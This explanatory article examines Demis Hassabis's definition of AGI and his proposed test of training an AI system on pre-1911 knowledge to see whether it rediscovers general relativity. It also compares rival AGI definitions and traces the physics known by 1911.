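# Demis Hassabis's definition of AGI and the Einstein test

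## What Hassabis said in India in February 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with abilities as broad as those of a human mind. Researchers and companies do not agree on a more exact definition, or on how to recognise such a system. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer, co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) in 2010 and heads it today. He and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures.

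On a visit to India in February 2026, Hassabis restated his definition of AGI and proposed a test for it. The test is to train an AI system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

### Language models and knowledge cutoffs

The proposal depends on how current AI systems learn. Most of the well-known ones are built on a language model, a program that continues text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next, selects one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini produce their answers this way.

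Training makes those probabilities useful. Engineers collect a huge amount of text and have the model guess each next fragment from what comes before it. After each batch of guesses, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the fragment the writer actually used more probable. Nobody enters the rules of grammar or the facts of history by hand; the model learns them to the extent that they help with prediction. 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026), a Chinese essay on the test, describes the core of this process as predicting the most likely next content from existing content. The reporter 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, similarly describes models that learn correlations from masses of data and answer new questions with the statistically most probable answer. Both articles express doubt that current systems of this kind could do what Einstein did.

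A model's training data contains nothing written after a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff. Once training ends, the developer normally releases the model with its internal numbers fixed. Mathrubhumi (2026) quoted Hassabis describing such systems as "kind of frozen and put out into the world". A frozen model can still read a newer document that a user supplies, but reading it does not change those numbers.

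A commercial model's training cutoff is set for practical reasons and usually falls some months before release. Hassabis's test depends on the cutoff. A present-day model has trained on a century of textbooks about general relativity, so its correct account of the theory is no evidence that it could have discovered it. A model with a 1911 cutoff would have no such account to draw on, because Einstein had not yet finished the theory, and would have to work it out from the physics of the time.

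### The exchange in Bengaluru

Hassabis made the proposal on Tuesday 17 February 2026 at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc), a research university in Bengaluru. He was speaking with the institute's director, Govindan Rangarajan, in a fireside chat about AI and scientific progress moderated by Varun Mayya. The institute later published a lightly edited transcript, IISc's *Fireside Chat*, which is the best record of what Hassabis said. In a conversation soon afterwards, which The Singju Post transcribed, he remembered a big lecture with about 700 students.

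Mayya raised AGI after the discussion had covered drug discovery, video games and the value of knowing more than one field. He said he had grown up reading Isaac Asimov's science fiction and expecting AGI to arrive one day. When Gemini came out, it felt like AGI to him, but then he found himself moving the goalposts. So he asked Hassabis which capability would make him say "That's AGI!"

Hassabis began his answer by defining AGI as "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities that humans can", a definition he said had never changed in the 20 to 30 years he had worked on the subject. He used the human brain as the standard because it is the only known proof that general intelligence is possible, which he said was part of why he studied neuroscience. He acknowledged that the bar is high, since a system would have to do everything people can do with their very flexible brains.

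An audience member later returned to this and asked why anyone should build an intelligence similar to ours instead of a different one that works alongside it. Hassabis replied that the brain is roughly a Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, and that a general system would therefore need about the same set of abilities. He said humans are the only known example because other animals are not general enough. He distinguished this scientific reason from an economic one, which is that it is probably more efficient to develop one general system and apply it to special fields than to develop hundreds of specialised ones.

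After giving the definition, Hassabis said that current systems are not good at true creativity, continual learning (the transcript has "continued learning") or long-term planning. Continual learning means learning from experience after release, which a frozen model does not do. The next day, he told a New Delhi audience that systems can plan over the short term but cannot really do so over longer periods.

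An earlier part of the IISc conversation clarifies what he meant by creativity. Mayya had asked how a scientist develops taste, the sense of which problems deserve attention, and Hassabis broke taste down into intuition and creativity. He thought it was probably the hardest thing in science and the hardest for machines to mimic, and he said it separates great scientists from good ones. In his account, technical skill is not enough to discover something new. A scientist also has to ask the right question and form a hypothesis, which they learn partly from teachers and otherwise by doing research. He expected that machines would also need to experiment actively, and he left open whether they could acquire taste at all.

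He also complained about inconsistency. Some systems can win gold medals on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, but still fail at fairly simple mathematics if the question is worded in a certain way. Hassabis calls this "jagged intelligence" and said a true general intelligence should not have it.

Directly after this list, Hassabis said the test he would look for was perhaps to train a system with "a knowledge cutoff of say 1911" and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein had. The transcript dates Einstein's achievement to 1950, which is plainly a mistake for 1915 and probably a mishearing, since the two numbers sound alike. Hassabis called the exercise "a true test of whether we have a full AGI system". He thought today's systems clearly could not pass, and he put full AGI "still a few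 years away" but expected it to be possible eventually.

Hassabis described the test loosely. He said "maybe", "say 1911" and "that's the kind of test", and did not explain how anyone would run it. Mayya then turned to Rangarajan, who said he was only a consumer of AI and would defer to Hassabis on the question.

### What he said at the summit in New Delhi

Most press accounts place these words at the India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February, rather than in Bengaluru. The mistake is understandable, because Hassabis spoke at the summit on each of the two days after the Bengaluru event, partly on the same themes. Zaruko's blog post *The Einstein Test* gives the right city, date and moderator but treats the IISc chat as part of the summit. Hassabis distinguished the two in his summit keynote, where he mentioned time spent in Bangalore, the older name of Bengaluru, "prior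 to the summit", although the summit had opened the day before the chat.

His first appearance in New Delhi was a conversation on Wednesday 18 February with Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the department of data science and AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The conversation was part of the summit's research symposium, according to AI Spectrum India's *Demis Hassabis Highlights AI Driven Scientific Discovery at Research Symposium*. *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Panda, 2026) dates it to Tuesday, but IANS's *AGI on the horizon, AI a huge opportunity for India's youth* (2026) and Mathrubhumi both give Wednesday, and Hassabis was in Bengaluru on Tuesday.

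The forecast that most headlines carried comes from this conversation. Hassabis called the present a "threshold moment" and said AGI was on the horizon, "maybe in the next five to eight years", as Panda quoted him. He named much the same shortcomings as the day before: frozen models, weak long-term planning and jaggedness. He said systems are very good at some things and very poor at others, "including sometimes the same thing".

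He also described how he expected AGI to be developed. Models such as Gemini would be a critical part of it, because they learn something like a model of how the world works from existing information. He expected AGI to also need planning and reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward. So the AGI he had in mind was not necessarily a language model alone. His wording of the 1911 test in Bengaluru doesn't limit it to language models either, since he referred to "an AI system".

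In a short keynote on Thursday 19 February, Hassabis gave a different timeframe, saying AGI was now "maybe within the next five years", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Demis Hassabis* (2026). The transcript has obvious errors in names, but Outlook Business' *AGI among Most Momentous Periods in Human History, Requires Careful Navigation* reported the same phrase, so the five-year figure is unlikely to be a transcription error. Hassabis also guessed that AGI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, over perhaps a decade instead of a century.

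Within three days, Hassabis predicted AGI in "a few years", in five to eight years and within five years. The last two estimates overlap only at five years. He attached a "maybe" to both numbers, so the estimates are not very precise and are not evidence that he changed his mind. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that later in 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years.

It is unclear whether Hassabis repeated the 1911 test in New Delhi. The transcript of his keynote mentions his visit to IISc but no test. The evidence for his conversation with Ravindran is mixed. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI Still Cannot Match the Human Brain* describes that session at length and includes the benchmark of a model with only pre-1911 knowledge that derives general relativity. However, it paraphrases the benchmark and wrongly says that Einstein produced the theory "decades later",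 when the gap was four years. That phrase would fit the mistaken date of 1950 in the IISc transcript. The writer may have worked partly from a record of the Bengaluru event, but this is a guess.

Bursa's *Google DeepMind* (2026), an article published on 20 February in a Romanian financial newspaper, also reports that Hassabis proposed the test in New Delhi. Bursa drew on the Spanish news agency EFE, but explicitly credits it only for the forecast of five to eight years, not for the test. The article quotes Hassabis as calling current tools "encyclopedic experts" without a real creative dimension. That expression is in neither the IISc transcript nor the keynote. He may have used it with Ravindran or with reporters, or it may be a loose translation of something else he said, since his words were probably translated from English into Spanish, then into Romanian, and back into English.

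Unlike these two accounts, same-day reports of the Wednesday session by Observer, IANS, Panda and Mathrubhumi do not mention a test involving Einstein. The omission is most significant in Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), which discusses how anyone will confirm that AGI has arrived. It gives Hassabis's answer as "true creativity", the ability to formulate the right questions and hypotheses as well as to solve a conjecture, and the Einstein test would have been a natural illustration. News reports are selective, so he may well have brought the test up again on the Wednesday, but only the Bengaluru statement is secure.

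### How the remark became "the Einstein test"

Hassabis did not name the test in Bengaluru. Three days later, Bursa called it the "Einstein Test" and presented this as Hassabis's own term for a new criterion. On 23 February, the news site gentic.news used another name in *The 1911 Test* (2026), an item it had picked up from an account on X, and described the proposal as "what he calls a definitive test". By 25 February, The Asia Business Daily in South Korea had used "Einstein Test" in the headline of *DeepMind CEO*. Zaruko's blog post referred more cautiously to "what is now being called" the Einstein Test.

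Retellings made the remark firmer. The Asia Business Daily quotes Hassabis as saying that if a system can do this, "that would be AGI", but that unqualified statement is not in the IISc transcript. The rest of the quotation closely follows his Bengaluru answer, starting with the definition that has never changed, so the newspaper is very probably quoting what he said at IISc, despite its New Delhi dateline. It corrected the year to 1915. Its headline describes AGI as surpassing human intelligence, whereas Hassabis had asked for a system that can do what humans can.

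Bursa described the test as a way to tell systems that reproduce existing information from systems that generate original knowledge. That is narrower than the purpose Hassabis had given, which was to test whether a machine has every cognitive ability a human has.

The mistake about the venue persisted after the rival name had fallen out of use. In September 2026, seven months after the fireside chat, 张 still said Hassabis had made the proposal at the summit in New Delhi.

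## AGI defined as everything human minds can do

Hassabis defines AGI as "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities that humans can". He proposed the Einstein test to find out whether a system meets this definition, so any ambiguity in the definition carries over to the test. He gave his reasons most fully in Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika in the journal *Dædalus*. His wording there is almost the same, "all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has", but he gave the Einstein test a cutoff of 1910 instead of 1911.

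### What the words include

The word "all" excludes any system that lacks even one human capability, even if it surpasses people at everything else. It also makes the standard hard to apply, because nobody has a complete list of what people can do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes a list based on research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. It has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. The paper presents the list as a starting point for measurement.

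Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), also at Google DeepMind, point out in *From AGI to ASI* that people can do more as their tools and schooling improve. In the extreme case, people could match any machine by first building an artificial superintelligence (ASI) and then using it. To avoid counting this as a human ability, the researchers compare AGI with individual people of today.

"Cognitive" excludes physical skill. A guest on Science Friday's *What Is AGI* explained the same restriction in OpenAI's use of the term by noting that ChatGPT won't fix anyone's plumbing or put a new roof on a house. The boundary is not sharp, though, because working out why a pipe leaks is a cognitive task, and Burnell and colleagues include motor movements in the faculty they call generation. It is unclear from Hassabis's phrase how much of this a system without a body would have to do.

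"Exhibit" means that a system qualifies by what it does, whatever happens inside it. Burnell and colleagues likewise make no assumptions about the mechanism.

The hardest word to interpret in Hassabis's definition is "humans", which could mean a typical person, an outstanding one or the whole species. His reasons for choosing humans as the standard suggest which he means.

### Why the human brain is the standard

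Hassabis calls the brain the only "existence proof" of general intelligence. The term comes from mathematics, where one example is enough to prove that something exists. The brain is a good example because people do many things evolution cannot have prepared them for. In *Dædalus*, Hassabis noted that minds that evolved for hunting and gathering invented the scientific method and built telescopes, jets and computers.

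The human mind is one example of general intelligence, which proves that it is possible but does not show which of the mind's features are essential. Burnell and colleagues think that some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to artificial systems, and that these systems probably have some processes people lack. If so, a machine could be general without having every human ability. Meeting Hassabis's definition would then be one sure way to be general, but there might be others.

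Hassabis also argues from the theory of computation. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. A finite table of rules specifies what the machine writes, which way it moves and which internal state it enters next, based on its current state and the symbol on the current square. Turing proved that a single "universal" machine can imitate any other such machine if its tape contains a description of that machine's rules. Computer scientists generally accept that a universal machine can carry out any procedure made up of definite steps, given enough time and tape. An ordinary computer is universal in this sense, apart from its limited memory.

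In *Dædalus*, Hassabis described the brain as a biological approximation to a Turing machine, which in theory "could learn anything that is computable". He accepted that a finite brain has to specialise to some degree, citing the "no free lunch" theorem. Under this theorem, all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a method that does better on some must do worse on others. But he puts more weight on the brain's potential to learn almost anything, especially with the tools people build. In Bengaluru he concluded that a general system would need roughly the same abilities as a person.

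That conclusion does not follow from universality alone. A universal machine can perform any computable task if given the right program, but it may never find that program, or may need longer than the age of the universe to run it. A laptop is universal apart from its memory limit, and nobody considers it generally intelligent for that reason. Two universal machines can also differ greatly in what they do quickly and well, so universality does not single out the human set of abilities.

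### LeCun's objection

Hassabis used the Turing-machine argument in December 2025 in a public dispute with Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both men. On the podcast *The Information Bottleneck*, LeCun said "there is no such thing as general intelligence". In his view, people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans.

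One of his examples was chess. People are worse at it than machines, he said, because they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves. He also invoked Moravec's paradox. Decades ago, computers mastered calculus and other tasks that people consider uniquely intellectual, but robots still cannot do things that any cat can.

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but argued that the brain's architecture can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said that the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen may not play chess perfectly, but that it was amazing people could have invented the game at all, along with the rest of modern civilisation "from science to 747s".

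LeCun maintained his position. Crypto India Magazine's *Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun Clash* reports that he later clarified his objection, which was to using "general" to mean human.

LeCun and Hassabis both accept that brains specialise, so they agree on more than their tone suggests. LeCun judges generality by how well people perform across all tasks, including those their brains are badly suited to, while Hassabis judges it by what people can learn and invent. Even if LeCun is right, Hassabis can keep his definition, because it describes a system with all human cognitive capabilities, whether or not "general" is a good name for it.

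The reply does create a difficulty for Hassabis elsewhere. He wrote that AI foundation models, large multi-purpose models such as Gemini, are approximate Turing machines too. If this were enough for general intelligence, such models would already have it, but he denies that they are AGI. They must therefore differ from people in the abilities they actually show. His definition is better than his argument for it on this point, because the word "exhibit" refers to those abilities.

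### Jagged intelligence

Hassabis also requires an AGI to be consistent. In *Dædalus* he said that a human mathematician would not solve Olympiad problems and then fail elementary ones, as current models do. He added that an average person could easily find things that language models cannot do, such as learning a new game.

People's abilities are uneven too, but mostly between fields. A fine mathematician may be hopeless at languages. Jagged intelligence is stranger because an AI system can solve a hard problem and then fail an easier one in the same field.

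Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, provide a way to put a number on this, which they take from earlier work by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. They arrange tasks by difficulty, *h*, and write ψ(*h*) for a system's average success rate at that difficulty, from 0 to 1. An overall average hides the shape of this curve. Two systems can have the same average even though one fails on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. The researchers therefore calculate the spread *S* of a system's successes around their mean difficulty, *h̄*:

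S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

They define generality as 1/*S*. A general system in this sense succeeds at the easier tasks and then declines cleanly as tasks become harder.

A system that solves every task up to difficulty 4 and none beyond has the same total success as one that solves half of the tasks at each difficulty up to 8. The first has a spread of about 2.3 and a generality of 0.43, while the second has a spread of about 4.6 and a generality of 0.22. The second system solves some problems that are far too hard for the first but fails half of the easiest ones, which is the pattern Hassabis complains about.

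The formula alone cannot test for AGI. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has a generality of about 3.5, far higher than the other two, though it can do almost nothing. Consistency is useful only once a system reaches a certain level of ability, and for Hassabis that level depends on which humans he has in mind.

### Which humans?

Because Hassabis treats the Einstein test as a true test for full AGI, he must be measuring AGI against either an outstanding individual such as Einstein or the species as a whole, with everything that any person has been able to do. Almost nobody alive in 1911, even among physicists, could have produced general relativity. If AGI meant a system with the abilities of a typical adult, failing the test would not count against a candidate, because typical adults would fail it too.

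His remarks in *Dædalus* suggest that AGI should be measured against the human species rather than an individual. He observed that the great artists, scientists and philosophers of history all had the same brain architecture. He thinks nobody can be sure they have built a fully general system until it matches "the entirety of what we know that brain architecture can do". No individual has ever had that range. Hassabis also wants any candidate system to cover the range of human abilities with "consistency across the board", which suggests that a single system has to do it all. An AI design would then not qualify if one trained copy discovered relativity and another composed great symphonies.

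A system that equaled an average adult at every cognitive task would count as AGI for Genewein and colleagues, who use the term for roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks. It would not meet Hassabis's definition, because it would be no more likely than an average adult to discover general relativity.

A system that matched the best human in each field would meet Hassabis's definition, but it would also be superior to every person who has ever lived, since nobody has been the best at everything. Genewein and colleagues think a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. They reserve the term ASI for a system that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything. Hassabis's AGI is thus well above what these researchers at his own company call AGI. It would be higher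 still if he counted things that people can only do together. He may count them, since one of his examples is the 747, which no one person could design and build.

A system that does everything except original science also falls short, even though most people never do original science. People might hardly notice the gap in everyday use, but Hassabis considers it central because he regards asking the right question as the hardest part of science. He told Manyika that an AI should be able to solve hard problems and also come up with a conjecture as meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about prime numbers. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, found new strategies, but Hassabis sets the bar higher. He would want to know whether a system could invent a game as elegant as Go.

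Conversely, a system that discovers theories but cannot plan a year ahead also fails the definition, since ordinary people make such plans and Hassabis listed long-term planning among the missing abilities in Bengaluru. It might still pass the Einstein test if the work did not require a long plan, or if the testers organised the work for it. Hassabis's approach in *Dædalus* accounts for this, because he wanted several clear examples of invention before he would even consider a system a candidate, and then an exhaustive search for flaws.

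Burnell and colleagues propose a method that could form part of such a search. They would give an AI system a large set of unpublished tasks for each of their ten faculties, and give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each faculty, they would then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms. A system above the median in all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in it.

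This method cannot test for the highest abilities in Hassabis's definition. A sample of ordinary adults is very unlikely to contain an Einstein, and the researchers warn that no practical sample would capture the full range of human abilities. They also decided against making creativity a separate faculty, because creative work has to be good as well as new, and judgements of quality are subjective and vary from field to field. They would instead measure related abilities, such as producing many different ideas. A system could therefore have an excellent profile without having made a discovery. The Einstein test covers what their method leaves out, and its result is easier to judge because physicists already agree that general relativity is good.

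### Rival definitions

Other definitions of AGI use different people as the standard, or count different tasks. OpenAI defines it as a highly autonomous system that does better than people at "most economically valuable work", according to *Google Just Rewrote the Rules for AGI*. This is easier to satisfy than Hassabis's definition in one way, because it requires "most" and not "all". A system that did everything except original science would probably qualify, since few jobs consist of original science. It is harder in other ways, because the system has to be autonomous and do better than people, whereas Hassabis only requires it to match them. The economic standard also ignores abilities that nobody pays for, and what it requires changes whenever the labour market does.

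The same article describes the view of François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmark of AI reasoning. He sees intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. This is close to the potential for learning that Hassabis admires in the brain, but different from already having every human skill.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has a lower standard. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that by AGI he meant a machine that can do the kinds of cognitive task people typically can, and possibly more. He has since described several stages, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. "Minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Superintelligence comes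 after that.

To recognise the minimal stage, Legg would first test a system on all the typical tasks. If it passed, teams with full access to the system's details would search for weak points. If they found none after months of work, the system would have reached that stage. This procedure gives consistency a practical meaning and does not require the system to make any great discovery.

Hassabis's AGI corresponds to Legg's Full AGI, so his forecasts are comparable to Legg's forecast for Full AGI. In December 2025 Legg gave a 50% chance of Minimal AGI by 2028, but that estimate is not for a system that could pass the Einstein test. In the December interview he expected Full AGI three to six years after Minimal AGI, or roughly 2031 to 2034. Hassabis's forecast in New Delhi of five to eight years gives the same dates. Kanchwala reported a later forecast from Hassabis of two to three years,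 which is considerably more optimistic than Legg's if Hassabis was still using the full standard.

*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, sets a standard between Legg's two stages. It defines AGI as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Such an adult could understand a good deal of physics but would not be expected to overturn it. Burnell and colleagues list the paper among existing efforts that they think do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

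### Whether the definition has "never changed"

In Bengaluru, Hassabis claimed that "we've always defined it and I've always defined it" this way, over 20 to 30 years. The term itself was less than 30 years old when he spoke. According to Burnell and colleagues, Mark Gubrud first used it in a 1997 paper, for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can do nearly any work that needs human intelligence. Legg independently coined it again in 2001 as a title for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The book defined AGI without using people as a standard, as systems with some self-understanding and self-control that could solve a variety of complex problems and learn to solve ones they had not known about when they were created.

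Legg also worked on a definition of intelligence that leaves humans out altogether. He and Marcus Hutter collected some 70 existing definitions and condensed them, in a sentence that Dhar and colleagues quote, to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their 2007 paper turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment with a goal, such as a game with a score. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there. K is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the environment, so simpler environments count for more. The sum runs over all computable environments. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K in every case, but Genewein and colleagues use it as a theoretical guide. On this scale, human ability is one region of a continuum that extends far above it.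 Three years later Legg founded DeepMind with Hassabis, so the company had a different conception of general intelligence available from the beginning.

The "we" in Hassabis's claim is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's publications. In 2023 its researchers published "Levels of AGI", a framework that treats intelligence as a continuum and rates systems on capability and generality. Genewein and colleagues equate one of its five levels, "Competent AGI", with median human ability on most cognitive tasks, and they adopt the same meaning in their own 2026 paper. Under either usage, a system could be AGI years before it could repeat Einstein's work.

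Hassabis has defined AGI consistently in recent statements. The definition he gave in the *Dædalus* conversation and the Bengaluru chat appeared again in September 2026, when Google DeepMind, which he then chaired, opened the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays about AGI. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the launch essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Kanchwala attributed a weaker version to him, human-level cognition across "a broad range of abilities", but that is a reporter's paraphrase and poor evidence that he changed his mind. These statements cover only a small part of the 20 to 30 years, so they do not show what he thought at the start.

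His list of what current systems lack has changed more. In an earlier interview, quoted in the forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he named reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory. In Bengaluru he named creativity, continual learning and long-term planning. The institute's directors said in September that the technology still lacked consistency and creativity, according to *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind* (2026). He complained of inconsistency on all these occasions. The list can get shorter while the definition stays the same, and the launch essay predicted that the remaining gaps would close soon.

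Legg, Hassabis and Manyika are the institute's three directors, and Legg is also an author of *From AGI to ASI*. In 2026 he therefore put his name to two different definitions of AGI, one that includes everything the human brain can do and one that requires only median human ability.

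## What general relativity required and what was known by 1911

The difficulty of the Einstein test depends on how much of general relativity existed by 1911. Einstein began work on the theory in the autumn of 1907 and finished it in November 1915, so Hassabis's 1911 cutoff falls about halfway through. A system trained on everything in print by then could build on some of Einstein's own ideas.

### Special and general relativity

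Einstein published special relativity in 1905. It rests on two assumptions: the laws of physics are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity, and all of them measure the same speed, c, for light in a vacuum. These seem to contradict each other, since an observer chasing a beam of light should see it recede more slowly. Einstein removed the contradiction by giving up the assumption that time is the same for everyone. Observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same moment. Each also finds that the other's clocks run slow and measuring rods are shortened in the direction of motion.

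In 1908 the mathematician Hermann Minkowski, who had taught Einstein in Zurich, combined space and time into a four-dimensional spacetime. Observers may disagree about the time dt and the distances dx, dy and dz between two neighbouring events, but they all get the same value for

ds² = c²dt² − dx² − dy² − dz²

This quantity plays the part of a squared distance in ordinary geometry, apart from the minus signs.

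Newton's theory of gravity conflicts with special relativity. In Newton's theory, the Sun pulls on the Earth instantly across 150 million kilometres. But in special relativity no influence can travel faster than light, and observers moving relative to each other can disagree about whether distant events happen at the same time.

General relativity explains gravity through geometry instead of a pull between masses. Matter and energy curve spacetime, and a freely falling body follows the straightest path available, called a geodesic. Two ships that leave different points on the equator and sail due north will meet at the pole because the Earth's surface is curved, although neither turns and nothing pulls them together. Similarly, a dropped stone and the Earth meet because spacetime is curved.

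To describe a curved spacetime, physicists replace Minkowski's fixed formula with a more general one:

ds² = Σ g_μν dx^μ dx^ν

Here μ and ν each run over the four coordinates. The coefficients g_μν form the metric, a set of ten independent numbers at every point. Far from all matter they can take Minkowski's constant values, but near a star they vary from place to place. Einstein's field equations determine how:

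R_μν − ½ g_μν R = (8πG/c⁴) T_μν

The left side measures curvature. The Ricci tensor, R_μν, and the curvature scalar, R, are calculated from the metric and its rates of change. On the right, T_μν describes the density and flow of energy and momentum, and G is Newton's gravitational constant. Each of these arrays is a tensor, so its components change by a fixed rule when the coordinates change. The equations therefore keep the same form in every coordinate system, a property called general covariance.

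In *Albert Einstein's 1916 Review Article on General Relativity*, Sauer (2004) divides Einstein's route to these equations into three major steps: the equivalence principle in 1907, the metric in 1912 and the generally covariant field equations in 1915. Only the first predates Hassabis's cutoff.

### What a 1911 archive contains

An archive of everything printed by the end of 1911 would include special relativity, Minkowski's spacetime and several attempts to extend them. Minkowski and Henri Poincaré had each proposed a law of gravitation that agreed with special relativity. Arnold Sommerfeld had developed a four-dimensional vector calculus, and Max Laue had combined energy, momentum and stress in a single tensor, which became the right side of Einstein's equations.

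The mathematics of curvature that general relativity required already existed by 1911. Bernhard Riemann had generalised the geometry of curved surfaces to spaces with any number of dimensions, and Elwin Bruno Christoffel had extended Riemann's work in 1869. In 1901 Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita published a complete calculus of tensors. They applied it to mechanics, electrodynamics, heat and elasticity, but not to a new theory of gravity.

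Two kinds of measurement mattered, and the first concerned how bodies fall. Galileo and Newton already knew that all bodies fall with the same acceleration. In Newton's theory this is a coincidence between two quantities: a body's inertial mass, which resists acceleration, and its gravitational mass, which determines how strongly gravity pulls it. The Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös used a sensitive torsion balance to test whether the two are equal. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), which uses this history to argue that language models cannot invent physical principles, gives his precision as one part in a billion. The full report of Eötvös's best measurements appeared only in 1922, so a 1911 archive might hold a less exact figure. Einstein seems to have learned of the work only in 1912, after writing to the physicist Wilhelm Wien to ask how one might test the equality, so the archive would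 contain evidence that he apparently didn't have in 1911.

The other measurement was of Mercury's orbit, an ellipse that slowly turns, so that its perihelion, the point nearest the Sun, moves forward. The pull of the other planets explains about 530 arcseconds of this per century, where an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree. About 43 more remained unexplained, and some astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. The unexplained figure was less certain at the time. Einstein cited 45 arcseconds, give or take 5, in his paper on Mercury, translated in Janssen and Renn's *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (2021). Simon Newcomb's 1895 figures, also in that paper, work out at about 41. Astronomers had also reported smaller anomalies for the Earth and Mars, which Einstein thought too uncertain to count. A system with the 1911 literature would have to judge for itself that Mercury's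 anomaly was the one to take seriously.

Einstein did not need any measurement made after 1911 to develop general relativity. Norton (2020) points out in *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics* that new experimental results were central to many other discoveries in physics but not to this one. The 1911 cutoff is fair in that respect, because the work that remained was theoretical.

### Einstein's papers of 1907 and 1911

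The archive also contains Einstein's early work toward general relativity. In October and November 1907, while writing a review article on special relativity, he became convinced that the equality of inertial and gravitational mass was the key to extending the theory to accelerated motion (Norton 1985). He compared a laboratory accelerating through empty space with one at rest in a uniform gravitational field. Objects fall to the floor in the same way in both. Einstein proposed that all other physical processes would also be the same in both, an idea that became known as the equivalence principle.

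The principle was useful because physicists could already calculate what happens in an accelerating laboratory. While a beam of light crosses the laboratory, the floor gains speed, so the beam appears to curve downward. By the principle, light must also bend in a gravitational field. Einstein drew this conclusion in 1907. He also concluded that clocks run slower where gravity is stronger, which shifts sunlight slightly towards the red, and that every form of energy has weight.

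Einstein returned to the subject in Prague in June 1911 with *On the Influence of Gravitation on the Propagation of Light* (Einstein, 1911). He explained in the opening that his earlier treatment did not satisfy him and that he now saw a way to test it. Stars next to the Sun should appear slightly out of place, and astronomers could look for this during a total eclipse.

A cutoff of "1911" is therefore ambiguous. The journal received the paper on 21 June and published it on 1 September. An archive that ends on 1 January 1911 lacks both the paper and Laue's work from that year, as does an archive with the 1910 cutoff that Hassabis gave in *Dædalus*. An archive that ends on 31 December 1911 includes a numerical prediction for the bending of starlight, a proposed observation and a strong hint that gravity and light are worth studying together.

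Both versions include the 1907 article, so both contain the equivalence principle. The testers would need a cutoff before the end of 1907 to withhold the principle. That cutoff would also remove Minkowski's four-dimensional spacetime, so the system would have to supply two major ideas instead of one.

### From the speed of light to the metric

In 1911 Einstein had a principle and some consequences, but no equation that determined the gravitational field of a given body. He submitted one to the journal *Annalen der Physik* in February 1912, for fields that do not change with time. In an accelerating laboratory the speed of light varies with height, so he let c vary from place to place and used it to represent the strength of gravity. His equation,

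∇²c = kcσ

closely resembles Newton's. The left side measures how c varies in space, σ is the density of matter and k is a constant.

Within a month, Einstein found a serious fault in his equation. As Norton explains, he imagined several masses held apart by a rigid, weightless frame. According to the equation, the forces between them would not cancel, and the whole structure would start to move by itself. Einstein fixed this by adding a term for the energy of the gravitational field, which made that energy a source of gravity too. But with the new term, the equivalence principle held only in infinitely small regions.

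Max Abraham, a physicist in Milan, had meanwhile taken up a variable speed of light in a rival theory, which also covered fields that change with time. Einstein showed that the theory was inconsistent with special relativity even over small regions. According to Sauer, though, Abraham's work showed Einstein how powerful a four-dimensional formulation could be and prepared him for the metric.

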